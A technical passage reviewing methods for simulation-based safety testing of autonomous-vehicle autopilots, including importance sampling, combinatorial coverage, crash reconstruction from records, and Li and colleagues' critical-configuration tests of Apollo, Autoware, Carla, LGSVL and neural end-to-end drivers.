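The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the tester makes the wrong events frequent. Suppose the car ahead also drifts over the lane marking in one encounter in 100, and the autopilot crashes in 5% of these cases. This adds 0.0005 to the true crash rate, five times as much as hard braking. If the car drifts in only one simulated run in 10,000, a thousand runs will probably include no drift at all. The estimate then stays near 0.0001 and looks reliable because it is based on 50 crashes. If a drift occurs and leads to a crash, that single crash is weighted by 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100, which raises the estimate to about 0.1.

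In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to decide when the surrounding cars should do something dangerous. Most moments in traffic don't affect safety, so they removed these from the training data and joined the rest together. The network could then learn from the few moments that determine whether a crash happens. Weighting the results still gave an estimate for ordinary traffic. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *Research on methods for constructing typical safety test scenarios in autonomous driving* that the surrounding cars in such methods vary in too few ways to represent the full range of scenarios.

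### Combining conditions

Combinatorial testing doesn't look for danger at all. It aims for t-wise coverage, as in Amersbach and Winner's estimates. With two kinds of road surface, light and vehicle, there are eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair:

| Test | Road | Light | Other vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Car |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Motorcycle |
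| 3 | Wet | Day | Motorcycle |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Car |

For larger problems, a common algorithm repeatedly adds the test that covers the most remaining pairs. The saving grows quickly with the size of the problem. Four conditions with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine tests can cover all the pairs.

An autopilot that fails only for a motorcycle on a wet road at night would pass all four tests. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that found pairwise tests catch about 70% of a system's defects and three-way tests up to 90%, with little improvement beyond that. They therefore test three-way combinations for the aspects of vehicle movement that matter most to safety, and pairs for everything else, such as weather and the number of lanes. They did not measure these percentages in their own tests, and an autopilot may have more faults that depend on many conditions at once.

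Numerical values such as speeds and gaps cause a further problem, because testers must first divide them into ranges. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a common procedure. Testers choose a combination of ranges, draw random values from them, group the resulting scenarios into clusters by similarity and run the centre of each cluster. This saves many runs, but the centre of a cluster is a typical case, so the procedure could easily miss a fault that occurs only at gaps of 103 to 106 metres.

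Combinatorial testing gives a clear measure of progress. After three of the four tests above, the tester has covered nine of twelve pairs, or 75%. *WM-Cov* (2026) applies the same idea to the outcomes of runs, for example by counting the combinations of interaction type and risk level that have occurred. But the percentage depends on which conditions the tester listed. If pedestrians aren't on the list, the tests can reach 100% without including any.

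### Rebuilding crashes from records

Accident records show which conditions have led to real crashes, including some that a tester might not think of. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, use language models to turn such records into simulations. They started with 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. They then removed records that had no readable description or that involved manoeuvres their simulator could not easily reproduce, which left 235.

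They sorted these by type of road, by whether each vehicle was turning or driving straight, and by whether there were roadworks. They then divided the crashes into 20 groups, using both these categories and the written descriptions, and created one scenario for each group in three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the description of a crash, leaving out irrelevant details and changing whatever the simulator can't reproduce.
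2. A second model converts the text into numbers, such as speeds and starting positions.
3. If the vehicles don't collide, a third model adjusts the numbers to bring them closer together.

The ego vehicle followed a standard set of rules for keeping its distance from the car ahead. Four of the 20 scenarios ended in a collision on the first attempt. One round of adjustments reduced the smallest gap in 14 of the other 16, although in most of them the vehicles still stayed more than five metres apart. Even so, the tests showed that the ego vehicle often hit traffic cones at roadworks, crashed sideways in a roundabout, and sometimes braked too early and then moved jerkily.

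The roadworks cases show why the records are useful. Only nine of the 235 crashes involved roadworks, so random selection could easily have missed them. Li and colleagues' nominal conditions exclude roadworks.

The weak point is that the language models change or invent details. Parashar and Fan counted 17 of the 20 scenarios as matching their intended categories. One of the other three included roadworks that should not have been there. For another group, the records contained no useful description, so the model invented one in which the other driver enters the junction against the signal. In a third group, both vehicles should have been turning left, but the model described the ego vehicle driving straight on. A scenario can therefore look like a reconstruction of a real crash when only its general type is real.

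The selection also narrows the evidence. Nine in ten records dropped out, and 214 of the remaining 235 crashes happened at intersections.

### Deciding which cases to keep

A search can produce hundreds of crashes, and a developer has to decide which ones to investigate. Four questions help:

- Could it happen on a real road?
- Could a competent driver have avoided it?
- How often would it occur?
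- Is it new, or a variation of a known failure?

One of AV-Fuzzer's crashes shows how hard these questions can be to answer. A car overtakes Apollo very closely, cuts in and slows down, and Apollo runs into the back of it. The autonomous driving company Pony.ai reported a similar real crash with a Tesla in Fremont, California. Guanpeng Li and colleagues believe that human drivers would usually avoid such a crash, because they would see what the other driver was about to do and brake early. But once the car had cut in and slowed down, Apollo had too little room to stop, so whether the crash was avoidable depends on when you expect the autopilot to react. The search doesn't show how often the situation occurs. All 59 crashes fell into five types, so many were variations of one another.

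Comparing generated crashes with accident records can help answer the first and third questions. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, compared simulated crashes from the DeepScenario dataset with real ones that companies had reported in California, looking at weather, light, road surface, road conditions and type of collision. Individual simulated crashes resembled real ones, but the proportions differed significantly, so such a dataset can contain plausible crashes without accurately showing how common they are.

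Dynasto automates the second and fourth questions for a motorway with two vehicles. To decide whether a crash was avoidable, it checks how much room the other car left when it cut in or braked in front of the ego vehicle. Humeniuk and colleagues calculate the required distance as

d = (v_f² − v_l²) / (2a) + v_f · τ + 5 metres,

where v_f is the speed of the vehicle behind, v_l is the speed of the vehicle in front, a is the braking of both (5 m/s²) and τ is the reaction time (0.2 seconds). If the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s and the other car cuts in at 20 m/s, it must leave 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 metres. Dynasto discards the crash if the other car leaves less. It also discards crashes in which the other car speeds up behind the ego vehicle and hits it.

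The result depends heavily on the reaction time. If both vehicles drive at 25 m/s, the required distance is only 10 metres, which a car covers in 0.4 seconds. With a reaction time of one second, it would be 30 metres. A cut-in at 15 metres is therefore a fair test by Dynasto's standard, though many human drivers could not avoid a crash if the other car then braked hard.

Other testers run a second autopilot through the same situation and keep the case only if this reference autopilot avoids the crash. Li and colleagues warn that the reference may crash even when a safe response exists, causing the tester to discard a fair test.

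Dynasto first uses reinforcement learning to find manoeuvres that cause avoidable crashes, then uses a genetic algorithm to replay them from different starting positions and speeds. With 4,000 runs in total, this produced 60% to 70% more avoidable crashes than reinforcement learning alone. However, the test was easy, with a two-dimensional simulator and two small neural networks as autopilots.

To find duplicates, Dynasto first removes crashes in which the vehicles' positions and speeds were nearly the same. It then represents each remaining crash as a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, brakes, collision". The difference between two crashes is the number of events that need to be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. If the other car brakes for one time step longer in the second crash, the difference is one. A clustering program groups crashes that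 differ only slightly from each other, which reduced about 200 crashes for each autopilot to about 12 types. In one type, the ego vehicle fails to brake when the car ahead slows down. In another, it copies the other car's lane change and hits it from the side.

The number of crash types depends on how the crashes were sorted as well as on the autopilot. Humeniuk and colleagues adjusted the clustering until it agreed with about 100 crashes that they had sorted by hand, so stricter sorting by hand would have given more types. A developer who fixes one crash also has to rerun the others of its type, because crashes with the same sequence of events can have different causes in the software.

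### The dispute over unavoidable crashes

Li and colleagues consider many generated crashes to be false rejections, which prove nothing about the autopilot. Besides the analysis of AV-Fuzzer, they cite a study of another fuzzing program, DriveFuzz, in which other vehicles were responsible for 10 of 31 accidents. In tests that used reinforcement learning to control the other vehicles, between 5.9% and 36.7% of the accidents were not the ego vehicle's fault.

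They see two ways to control other vehicles. A vehicle can follow a fixed path and ignore the ego vehicle, but then a crash is informative only if the other vehicle has priority. A vehicle that reacts to the ego vehicle can create harder situations, but they think making it challenging without making the test impossible is as difficult as designing a safe autopilot.

Others hold that an autopilot has to cope with rule-breakers because real traffic contains them. Zhang and colleagues write that an automated vehicle should tolerate some misbehaviour, and they consider it a system flaw if the vehicle can't. They admit that the boundary is vague, since nobody has a method for completely defining an operational design domain.

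Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi consider even unavoidable collisions potentially relevant, possibly because an autopilot can still make a crash less severe. If an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² can't prevent the impact, but it reduces the speed to 8.9 m/s and removes 80% of the kinetic energy. A test that records only "crash" gives the same result for an autopilot that brakes and one that does nothing.

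Distinguishing between breaking the rules and making a crash unavoidable resolves much of the disagreement. If another driver runs a red light 80 metres ahead of a slow ego vehicle, the ego vehicle has plenty of time to stop, but at five metres it has none. Li and colleagues require that at least one safe response exist, which would allow the 80-metre test. By restricting themselves to nominal conditions, they exclude many fair tests along with the unfair ones.

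A scripted car that runs a red light at a fixed time may be gone before a cautious ego vehicle arrives, so the autopilot passes the test without facing the problem. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adjusting the other cars' speeds and routes during the run. The method judges the autopilot only after checking that the intended encounter took place. It produced the red-light encounter in all three attempts, while three other methods each produced it in one or two. But it does not require that the ego vehicle can still avoid the crash, so a tester would have to check that separately.

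### What the results can show

A crash and a clean result mean different things depending on how the tester chose the cases:

| Method | What a crash shows | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation, fuzzing and adaptive stress testing | The autopilot can fail in this way, if a safe response existed | The program found nothing with the manoeuvres and time it had |
| Importance sampling | How much this kind of crash adds to the overall rate, if the assumed probabilities are right | The rate is probably low, if the simulation made all the important dangers frequent enough |
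| Combinatorial testing | Which combination of conditions to investigate | No listed pair or triple caused a failure at the values tested |
| Crash records | The autopilot can fail in a type of situation known from real roads | The autopilot handled one version of each type |

Saved crashes are useful for checking whether a repair worked, but less so for judging the repaired autopilot as a whole, because the search found them by exploiting the old version's weaknesses. The tester therefore has to search again after each major change.

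## Running the tests and reading the verdicts: defects in open autopilots

The formulas for critical configurations predict what a vehicle could safely do at the limit, but finding out what an autopilot does there requires running tests. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested four open-source autopilots: Apollo 8.0, Autoware.universe 1.0, and the autopilots built into the driving simulators Carla 0.9.15 and LGSVL 2021.3. They found defects in 3,962 of 14,506 tests, or 27%. The defects include collisions, software failures and vehicles that stop in the middle of a junction. The 27% is not a failure rate for real traffic, because the tests cluster around the hardest cases.

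### Connecting the autopilots to a simulator

Carla's autopilot runs directly in the Carla simulator. Apollo and Autoware do not, so Li and colleagues wrote a *bridge* for them. This program reads the state of every vehicle and traffic light from Carla, passes it to the autopilot, and translates the autopilot's output into movements in the simulator. They tested LGSVL separately, in an existing validation framework. The four autopilots need maps in four different formats, so Li and colleagues drew maps of the test roads in each format.

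The bridge can run several vehicles at once, each with its own copy of the autopilot. The same software drives both the ego vehicle and the arriving vehicle, while the front vehicle stands still. This makes mistakes easy to attribute, because a mistake by either moving vehicle is a fault in the autopilot under test.

The tests use the same roads as the calculations above: a merge, a lane change, a crossing at a yield sign and a crossing at traffic lights. The ego vehicle starts at 0, 5, 10 or 15 m/s for merges and yield-sign crossings, at 5 to 20 m/s for lane changes, and at 0 to 20 m/s for traffic lights. Its traffic light is green at the start of the run and turns yellow one time step later.

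Two runs of the same test could end differently, because the modules of Apollo and Autoware don't always run in the same order and the other two autopilots choose some of their settings at random. To prevent this, Li and colleagues forced Autoware's modules into a strict order, switched off an Apollo option that runs modules in parallel, and kept the random settings of the other two constant.

### What the oracle checks

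Collisions count as defects everywhere. At crossings, the oracle also checks four properties at every time step:

- p₁: Two vehicles must not be in the critical zone at the same time.
- p₂: The ego vehicle must not stop inside the critical zone.
- p₃: The ego vehicle must not enter the critical zone on a red light.
- p₄: The ego vehicle must not be in the critical zone when the cross street has a green light.

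The last two apply only at traffic lights. The oracle then gives each run one of these verdicts:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CS | *Caution, safe*: the ego vehicle waited, and nothing went wrong. |
| PS | *Progress, safe*: the ego vehicle went first, and nothing went wrong. |
| CU, PU | *Caution* or *progress, unsafe*: the ego vehicle waited or went first, but broke a property. CUp₁ means that it waited and broke p₁. |
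| Ae | The ego vehicle ran into the arriving vehicle. |
| Aa | The arriving vehicle ran into the ego vehicle. |
| Fsw | The autopilot's software failed. |
| Blk | The ego vehicle stopped partway and blocked the arriving vehicle. |

After a collision, the oracle assigns fault to the vehicle whose front end hit the other one. This rule is simple to program but can fault the wrong vehicle. When Autoware merged at 10 m/s, for example, the ego vehicle sometimes stopped at the merging point and left the arriving vehicle too little room to brake. The arriving vehicle hit it in the side and was therefore faulted (verdict Aa), although the ego vehicle caused the crash. The error doesn't change the number of defects, since Autoware drove both cars, but a developer who trusted the verdict would look for the fault in the wrong manoeuvre.

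### How to read a table of verdicts

Li and colleagues present the results as one table for each autopilot, situation and starting speed. Each row is a distance of the arriving vehicle from the merge or crossing, and each column is a distance of the front vehicle beyond it. This is an excerpt from the table for Apollo merging from a standstill:

| Arriving vehicle | Front vehicle at 0 m | 5 m | 30 m | 40 m | 85 m | 90 m | 320 m |
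|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | – | – | – | – | CS | CS | CS |
| 40 m | – | – | CS | CS | CS | CS | CS |
| 59.5 m | CS | CS | CS | CS | CS | CS | CS |
| 85 m | CS | CS | CS | CS | CS | CS | CS |
| 90 m | CS | PS | PS | CS | CS | **Ae** | **Ae** |
| 95 m | CS | PS | PS | PS | PS | PS | PS |
| 320 m | CS | PS | PS | PS | PS | PS | PS |

A dash marks a case that they left out because the arriving vehicle could not have stopped behind the front vehicle. The cases get easier towards the bottom right, where both vehicles are far away. A good autopilot should therefore have a block of CS at the top and left and a block of PS at the bottom right, with nothing between them.

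The calculated limit for this merge is 59.5 metres, the arriving vehicle's braking distance. Apollo waits when that vehicle is 85 metres away, which is safe but more cautious than necessary. At 95 metres it goes, which is also safe. But at 90 metres, it crashes whenever the front vehicle is 90 metres or more beyond the merge.

In these runs the ego vehicle stood still at first, then pulled out and hit the side of the arriving vehicle just as it reached the merging point. A car at 80 km/h takes about four seconds to cover 90 metres. If Apollo had pulled out at once, the arriving vehicle would have had 30 metres more than it needed to stop. If Apollo had waited a moment longer, the arriving vehicle would have already passed.

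The crashes are also easy to miss. A grid with 40-metre steps has rows at 80 and 120 metres, and Apollo does nothing wrong in either. The row at 90 metres exists only because the program refines the grid where the verdict changes.

The table for Apollo changing lanes at 5 m/s is very different, with Fsw filling about half of it. Apollo waits safely as long as the arriving vehicle is no more than 95 metres behind. Software failures begin at 100 metres and continue into cases that should be easy, such as when the arriving vehicle is 320 metres behind and the front vehicle is 160 metres ahead. Apart from a few cases with the front vehicle at 35 metres, the lane change succeeds only when the arriving vehicle is at least 135 metres behind and the front vehicle is at least 165 metres ahead. The calculated limits for these two distances are 119.6 and 6.1 metres.

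All these failures happened while the ego vehicle was changing lanes. Li and colleagues attribute them mainly to Apollo failing to find a workable plan once the vehicle was moving. Such a failure matters more than a refusal to start, because it leaves the vehicle between two lanes without a plan.

### The defects of each autopilot

At higher speeds, Apollo's lane changes often ended with the ego vehicle stopped between the lanes, in the way of the arriving vehicle. This happened in 212 of 2,688 lane-change tests, and the software failed in another 667. At 15 m/s, Apollo changed lanes safely only when the arriving vehicle was at least 180 metres behind and the front vehicle at least 190 metres ahead, although the calculated limits were 79.5 and 31.7 metres.

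At yield-sign crossings, Apollo had no collisions but broke a property in 500 of 903 tests. It typically drove into the critical zone and then stopped or crawled there while the arriving vehicle passed. At the traffic lights, it started from a standstill in every test, although it couldn't clear the junction before the cross street got its green light.

Autoware waited correctly in that test. But when it merged from a standstill, it made the same mistake as Apollo at different starting distances, 205 to 215 metres, pulling out just as the arriving vehicle got there. At 10 and 15 m/s, it often began to merge and then slowed down or stopped in front of the arriving vehicle. These two faults account for its 176 merging accidents.

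Autoware never changed lanes at all, in 381 tests. Li and colleagues found part of the reason in its lane-change policy, which calculates the safe distance to an arriving vehicle as

3 · v_a + v_a² / 2 − v_e² / 2,

where v_a is the arriving vehicle's speed and v_e is the ego vehicle's. The first term allows three seconds of travel. The other two amount to assuming that the arriving vehicle brakes at only 1 m/s², about as hard as a driver rolling up to a distant red light. The formula also has to be combined with a steering rule. While the ego vehicle is moving, Autoware steers at such a small angle that it would hit a stationary car in its old lane even if that car were 54 metres ahead. It steers more sharply only if it first plans to slow to a stop. With v_e = 0 and v_a = 22.2 m/s, the safe distance comes to 313 metres, just short of the largest distance in the tests.

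Carla's autopilot made the opposite mistake and pulled out in front of cars that were very close. When merging from a standstill, it collided with arriving vehicles that were about 14 to 28 metres away when it pulled out. At yield-sign crossings, it drove into the critical zone even when the arriving vehicle was already at its edge, unless a stationary car blocked the exit. Yet at 15 and 20 m/s it never changed lanes, even behind a stationary car with the next lane clear. It had no defects at the traffic lights, partly because it always waited when its initial speed was 10 m/s or more.

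LGSVL had the most accidents, at 803. When the front vehicle stood five metres beyond the merge, the ego vehicle stopped at the edge of the main road and the arriving vehicle, which in some cases had started 320 metres away, drove into it. LGSVL also failed all 53 tests at the traffic lights. It set off on green, braked when the light turned yellow and stopped inside the junction.

| Autopilot | Merge | Lane change | Crossing, yield sign | Crossing, traffic lights | Accidents, all tests |
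|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 8 of 1,002 | 894 of 2,688 | 500 of 903 | 17 of 61 | 23 |
| Autoware | 176 of 979 | 0 of 381 | 329 of 849 | 10 of 60 | 184 |
| Carla | 102 of 1,137 | 209 of 1,191 | 432 of 910 | 0 of 56 | 395 |
| LGSVL | 495 of 1,569 | 179 of 1,707 | 558 of 960 | 53 of 53 | 803 |

The first four columns of figures give the number of tests with a defect, but these counts are not a fair way to rank the autopilots. Autoware has no lane-change defects because it never attempted a lane change, and the oracle counts waiting as safe however long it lasts. Apollo has seven times as many lane-change tests as Autoware because the program adds tests near each change of verdict, which is also where most of the defects are. An autopilot with an irregular boundary between waiting and going therefore gets more tests, and more of them in situations where it fails.

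Defect rates aren't directly comparable across situations either, because the oracle checks p₁ and p₂ at yield-sign crossings but not at merges. Yield-sign crossings have by far the highest rate, with defects in 50% of tests against 17% for merges, but most of those defects are breaches of p₁ and p₂. A vehicle that stops a metre inside a 24-metre zone while another car crosses the far end breaches both, perhaps without danger. Accidents alone are more common at merges, occurring in 17% of tests against 6% at yield-sign crossings.

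The most useful result is that, in most tables, the autopilot waits safely when the other vehicles are close and goes safely when they are far away, and the defects lie at distances in between. Li and colleagues point out that an autopilot could avoid most of these defects by waiting until it can go safely. That is true, but making the autopilot more cautious would not by itself fix the problem. Autoware waited for a car that started 200 metres away but pulled out in front of one that started at 205.

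### Could the test set-up have caused the defects?

The autopilots received exact positions and speeds, so no defect can be due to a missed or misjudged car. In this respect the tests were easier than real driving.

The bridge is a more serious concern. Li and colleagues state that it only calls interfaces of the autopilots and the simulator and doesn't affect how the autopilots work internally. But a delay or a wrong conversion in a bridge, or an error in a home-made map, could still produce odd driving. Apollo and Autoware both ran through the bridge and both pull out at the worst moment, which is a little suspicious. A fixed delay could hardly explain this, however, because a car at 80 km/h needs about four seconds to arrive in Apollo's case and more than nine in Autoware's.

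Some of the findings have causes unrelated to the bridge. Autoware's failure to change lanes comes from its own formula and steering rule. Apollo's software failures are harder to judge, because the explanation is only that the planner found no workable plan, and the reason it found none is unclear. I would want a test on an official Apollo map before treating all 667 as faults in Apollo.

The scheduling changes impose strict ordering on Autoware, and Li and colleagues say the result is one of the ways the unmodified system could behave. A crash in the tests could therefore also happen in the original Autoware, but the tests don't show how often it would.

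Tests of Carla's and LGSVL's autopilots reveal little about vehicles meant for real roads. Carla's autopilot drives the background traffic in the simulator's own benchmark. LGSVL's can stop from 20 m/s (72 km/h) within five metres, an average deceleration of 40 m/s², about four times what ordinary tyres allow. Li and colleagues accept that results for such unrealistic vehicles are of limited value. Still, LGSVL's accidents show that even brakes this strong can't make up for an autopilot's bad decisions.

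The results are also specific to the four releases tested, all of which are at least two years old. Their developers could have fixed any of these faults since. Anyone can check, because Li and colleagues published the simulator, the maps, the bridge and the configured autopilots. In their acknowledgements, they credit two people at Huawei with independent experimental results that support the theory, but they give no details of the experiments.

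The researchers anticipate the objection that companies build commercial autopilots with more care than open-source ones, and reply that their results match what people have observed on real roads. This reply is weak, because similar-looking failures on the road may have other causes. The experiment is good evidence that the method finds faults and that two widely used open autopilots had serious ones, but it is not evidence about any commercial system.

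### Four neural autopilots and the Carla Leaderboard

In 2025, Li and colleagues tested four end-to-end autopilots with CCTest ("critical configuration testing"), a program they had built to apply the same method. The autopilots were Transfuser, InterFuser, MILE and LMDrive. MILE steers and brakes directly, while the other three output a path that a conventional controller follows. InterFuser also has a safety module that adjusts the speed along the planned path to avoid nearby vehicles. LMDrive is built around a large language model that can also process images.

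These autopilots received simulated camera images, and all except MILE also received data from lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The tests therefore covered perception as well as decisions, and did not need a bridge to supply ready-made object data. Li and colleagues ran each test five times because the simulated images vary slightly from run to run.

All four autopilots drive slowly. Transfuser never exceeded 4 m/s, InterFuser 5 m/s, and MILE and LMDrive 6.5 m/s (23 km/h). They started each test at a standstill or at 4 m/s. For InterFuser, the calculated limit for the arriving vehicle ranged from 2.3 metres at a merge to 24 metres at a yield-sign crossing. Li and colleagues warn that such low speeds can hide faults that would appear in faster traffic.

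Even so, the pattern from 2024 returned. When MILE merged from a standstill, it waited if the arriving vehicle was 7.5 metres away and merged safely if it was 12.5 metres away. At 10 metres it hit the vehicle in all five runs, for every position of the front vehicle from 40 metres onwards. InterFuser's merging crashes were less regular, but most fell in a similarly narrow band of distances. InterFuser did much worse at yield-sign crossings. When it started from a standstill and the arriving vehicle was 2.5 metres or less from the critical zone, it drove in anyway, and no run ended safely.

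Developers more often evaluate such autopilots on the *Carla Leaderboard*, a public benchmark that ranks them by a score. In version 1.0, which Li and colleagues used for the comparison, the ego vehicle drives long routes among 100 to 200 other cars. Along the way it meets ten types of difficult situation, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or cross traffic running a red light. The score is

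R × P,

where R is the percentage of the route that the vehicle completes and P is a penalty that starts at 1. Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies P by 0.50, each collision with a vehicle by 0.60, each collision with a fixed object by 0.65, each red-light violation by 0.70 and each ignored stop sign by 0.80.

An autopilot that completes 90% of a route but hits one car and runs two red lights scores 90 × 0.60 × 0.70² = 26.5. Another that commits no infractions but stops for good after 30% of the route scores 30. The score combines safety and progress, so a reader who sees only the total can't tell which of the two an autopilot lacks.

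The Leaderboard also deducts points for collisions that the ego vehicle could not have avoided. Li and colleagues classify only five of the ten types of situation as certain to have a safe response. In one of those five, the benchmark's scripted cars drive at up to 55 m/s, or 198 km/h. The background traffic starts from random positions at zero speed, so a car arrives at the critical distance only by chance.

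Li and colleagues found that their evaluation of the four autopilots differed significantly from the Leaderboard's, and they attribute this to how the two methods choose test cases and assess risk. CCTest can locate a crash that happens with a gap of 10 metres but not 7.5 or 12.5, whereas a few hours of random traffic might never produce that gap. But unlike CCTest, the Leaderboard covers ordinary driving.

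InterFuser passed almost all of CCTest's traffic-light tests, failing only when it started from a standstill with the front vehicle less than three metres beyond the junction. On closer inspection, Li and colleagues found that InterFuser also drove through lights that were already red. CCTest missed this because its tests begin as the light turns yellow, when there is still just enough time to cross, so an autopilot that ignores traffic lights drives straight on and passes the test.

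Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary scenarios would have exposed the fault. On the Leaderboard, each red light that InterFuser ran would have cut its score by 30%. One extra test with a steady red light would also have caught the fault, so the gap is easy to close once somebody knows about it. But it shows that passing every hard case doesn't prove an autopilot can manage the basics.

### CCTest and other testing tools

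Li and colleagues report that CCTest finds real defects more efficiently than existing tools. This is plausible for merges and crossings, where CCTest calculates the dangerous distances that a search program has to find by trial and error. It also wastes few runs on crashes that reveal no defect in the autopilot, since the autopilot under test drives every moving car and each car has a safe way out.

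However, the result comes from CCTest's own developers. It also depends on what counts as a defect, since CCTest leaves out drivers who break the rules.

The number of failed tests can also overstate the number of distinct faults. Li and colleagues criticised DoppelTest because its 52 accidents came down to four distinct ones, but the same criticism applies to their own totals. All 23 of Apollo's accidents are in two rows of its tables. Eight occurred in merges from a standstill with the arriving vehicle at 90 metres, and 15 in lane changes at 10 m/s with the arriving vehicle at 60 metres. The tests within each row differ only in the position of a parked car, so a developer would probably have two faults to fix.

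## Whether passing the hardest test covers the easier ones

When merging from a standstill, Apollo waited safely at the calculated limit of 59.5 metres but crashed at 90 metres. A tester who ran only the limit case would have missed those crashes. Testing only critical configurations saves work only if a pass at the limit is evidence about the cases left out, and that depends on how the autopilot makes its decisions.

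### How one pass can stand for many

A merge or crossing test has four starting values: the ego vehicle's distance x_e and speed v_e, and the distances x_a and x_f of the arriving and front vehicles. Ten values for each make 10,000 tests. In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed three reductions, each of which relies on a property of the autopilot:

- *Rationality* lets a pass at the smallest workable x_a and x_f cover all larger distances. This leaves one test for each combination of x_e and v_e, or 100.
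- *Determinacy* means that an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre from one state also completes it when started from any state along the way. The tester then needs only the largest x_e, because a run from there passes through the nearer positions. Ten tests remain, one for each speed.
- *Monotonicity* means that a vehicle with a lower starting speed takes at least as long to cover a given distance and is no faster at the end of it. Two tested speeds then cover the speeds between them.

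In an example of the last reduction, an ego vehicle is 30 metres from a crossing, accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 6 m/s², while cross traffic travels at 80 km/h. The critical zone is treated as a point. From 10 m/s, the ego vehicle can go if x_a is at least 53.7 metres and x_f is at least 18.3 metres. From 15 m/s, it needs 39.7 and 28.8 metres. At any speed in between, it can go if x_a is at least 53.7 metres and x_f is at least 28.8 metres, the larger value for each distance. These limits exclude some safe cases, such as an arriving vehicle at 45 metres when the ego vehicle starts at 14 m/s, but narrower speed intervals recover most of them.

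An autopilot can pass the test at the calculated limit by waiting, as Apollo did at 59.5 metres, but this shows only that it can stop. To infer that it would also pass at larger distances, the tester needs a run in which it went ahead safely. The tester therefore has to start at the limit and increase the distance until the autopilot goes, and even then the inference may fail.

### Where rationality fails

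In the 2024 tests by Li and colleagues, Apollo merged at 15 m/s when the arriving vehicle was 65 to 85 metres away, but waited when it was 90 to 150 metres away. None of these runs ended in a crash, but the choice is backwards because Apollo merged at distances below the calculated limit of 103.3 metres and waited at distances well above it. When the arriving vehicle is 65 metres away and Apollo accelerates fully, Apollo reaches the merging point with that vehicle only about 21 metres from it, and the vehicle needs 59.5 metres to stop. A tester who stopped after the pass at 65 metres would have expected Apollo to merge at every larger distance.

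Needless waiting mostly causes delay. An autopilot that proceeds safely in a hard case but fails in an easier one is a more serious problem. Li and colleagues looked for both problems in their tests of Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL and of the four end-to-end autopilots. They also checked determinacy by comparing how each autopilot braked and accelerated from different starting points.

| Autopilot | Breaches of rationality, as a share of tests | Determinate when braking | Determinate when accelerating |
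|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Needless waiting in 12.7% of merges; failures in 3.9% of lane changes | No | No |
| Autoware | None found | No | No |
| Carla | None found | No | No |
| LGSVL | None found | Yes | No |
| InterFuser | Failures in 1.7% of merges and 3.8% of lane changes | No | No |
| MILE | Failures in 7.3% of traffic-light crossings | No | No |
| Transfuser | Failures in 4.2% of merges | No | No |
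| LMDrive | Failures in 4.9% of merges | No | No |

The "none found" entries leave out *transition failures*, which happen where an autopilot switches from waiting to going. Li and colleagues don't count these as breaches, even though an autopilot can pass a harder test and fail an easier one this way. Autoware, for example, waited when the arriving vehicle was 200 metres away but crashed when it was 205 to 215 metres away. All eight autopilots had transition failures at merges, so even for the three "rational" ones, a tester can skip only the cases beyond the point where the autopilot has begun to go safely.

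An autopilot can also be rational but unsafe. Autoware, Carla and LGSVL had accidents in 8%, 12% and 19% of their 2024 tests, while Apollo, which breached rationality in two ways, had accidents in 0.5%. These rates depend on which tests the program happened to add.

Testers can also look for inconsistency without calculating a limit. According to Li and colleagues, some autopilots pass a test and then fail it when the tester rotates the whole scene on the map, even though every distance and speed between the vehicles stays the same. Rotating a scene takes little effort, and if the verdict changes, the autopilot or the test set-up has a fault.

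### Why braking distances may not add up

Braking is the simplest manoeuvre, so it is a good place to look at determinacy. Suppose a vehicle brakes from speed v₀ and passes a lower speed v₁ on the way. If its braking is determinate, then

B(v₀) = (distance covered while slowing from v₀ to v₁) + B(v₁).

A vehicle with constant deceleration b meets this condition, because

v₀² / 2b = (v₀² − v₁²) / 2b + v₁² / 2b.

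Passing the hardest test doesn't cover the easier ones for Apollo, because its braking builds up gradually. When Apollo brakes from 20 m/s, it stops in 50 metres, and about 21 of those metres remain when it has slowed to 15 m/s. When it starts braking at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 metres. If an obstacle is 25 metres ahead when Apollo is travelling at 15 m/s, it will stop in time if it has been braking from 20 m/s but crash if it is only starting to brake.

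The cause is harmless. In the run from 20 m/s, the brakes are already fully on when the vehicle reaches 15 m/s, while in the other run they have yet to build up. The two vehicles therefore have the same position and speed but different decelerations. If the tester counts deceleration as part of the state, this particular breach disappears, but the state then needs a fifth parameter. Much of what Li and colleagues report as non-determinate braking may therefore come from describing the vehicle with too few parameters.

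Gradual braking probably doesn't explain all of the difference in stopping distance. Li and colleagues compared Apollo's stopping distance from 27.5 m/s with the distance a vehicle braking from 30 m/s still needs once it has slowed to 27.5 m/s. The difference was 26.0 metres, and Apollo's gradual braking, with the limits used above, accounts for about 19 metres of it. For Autoware the difference was 22.1 metres. LGSVL is the only autopilot with determinate braking, but its brakes are unrealistically strong, so it isn't a good model for the others.

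Carla's autopilot approached a yield-sign crossing at 5 m/s from 11.05 metres away, with the arriving vehicle at 27.6 metres. It accelerated and crossed safely. After the first 2.7 metres, it was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the arriving vehicle was 20.75 metres away. When Li and colleagues started a new run from those positions and speeds, the autopilot accelerated less and collided with the arriving vehicle. The successful run therefore did not cover every state it passed through, even if the crash happened because the new run began without the acceleration built up in the old one.

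### When the simulator gives different results

Determinacy differs from *determinism*, which means that identical inputs always give identical results. An autopilot that always needs 31.7 metres from 15 m/s is deterministic, even if it needs only 21 metres when it is already braking. Determinism also depends on the simulator. If the same test ends safely in one run and in a crash in the next, engineers call it *flaky*, and a single failure at an easy distance may be noise.

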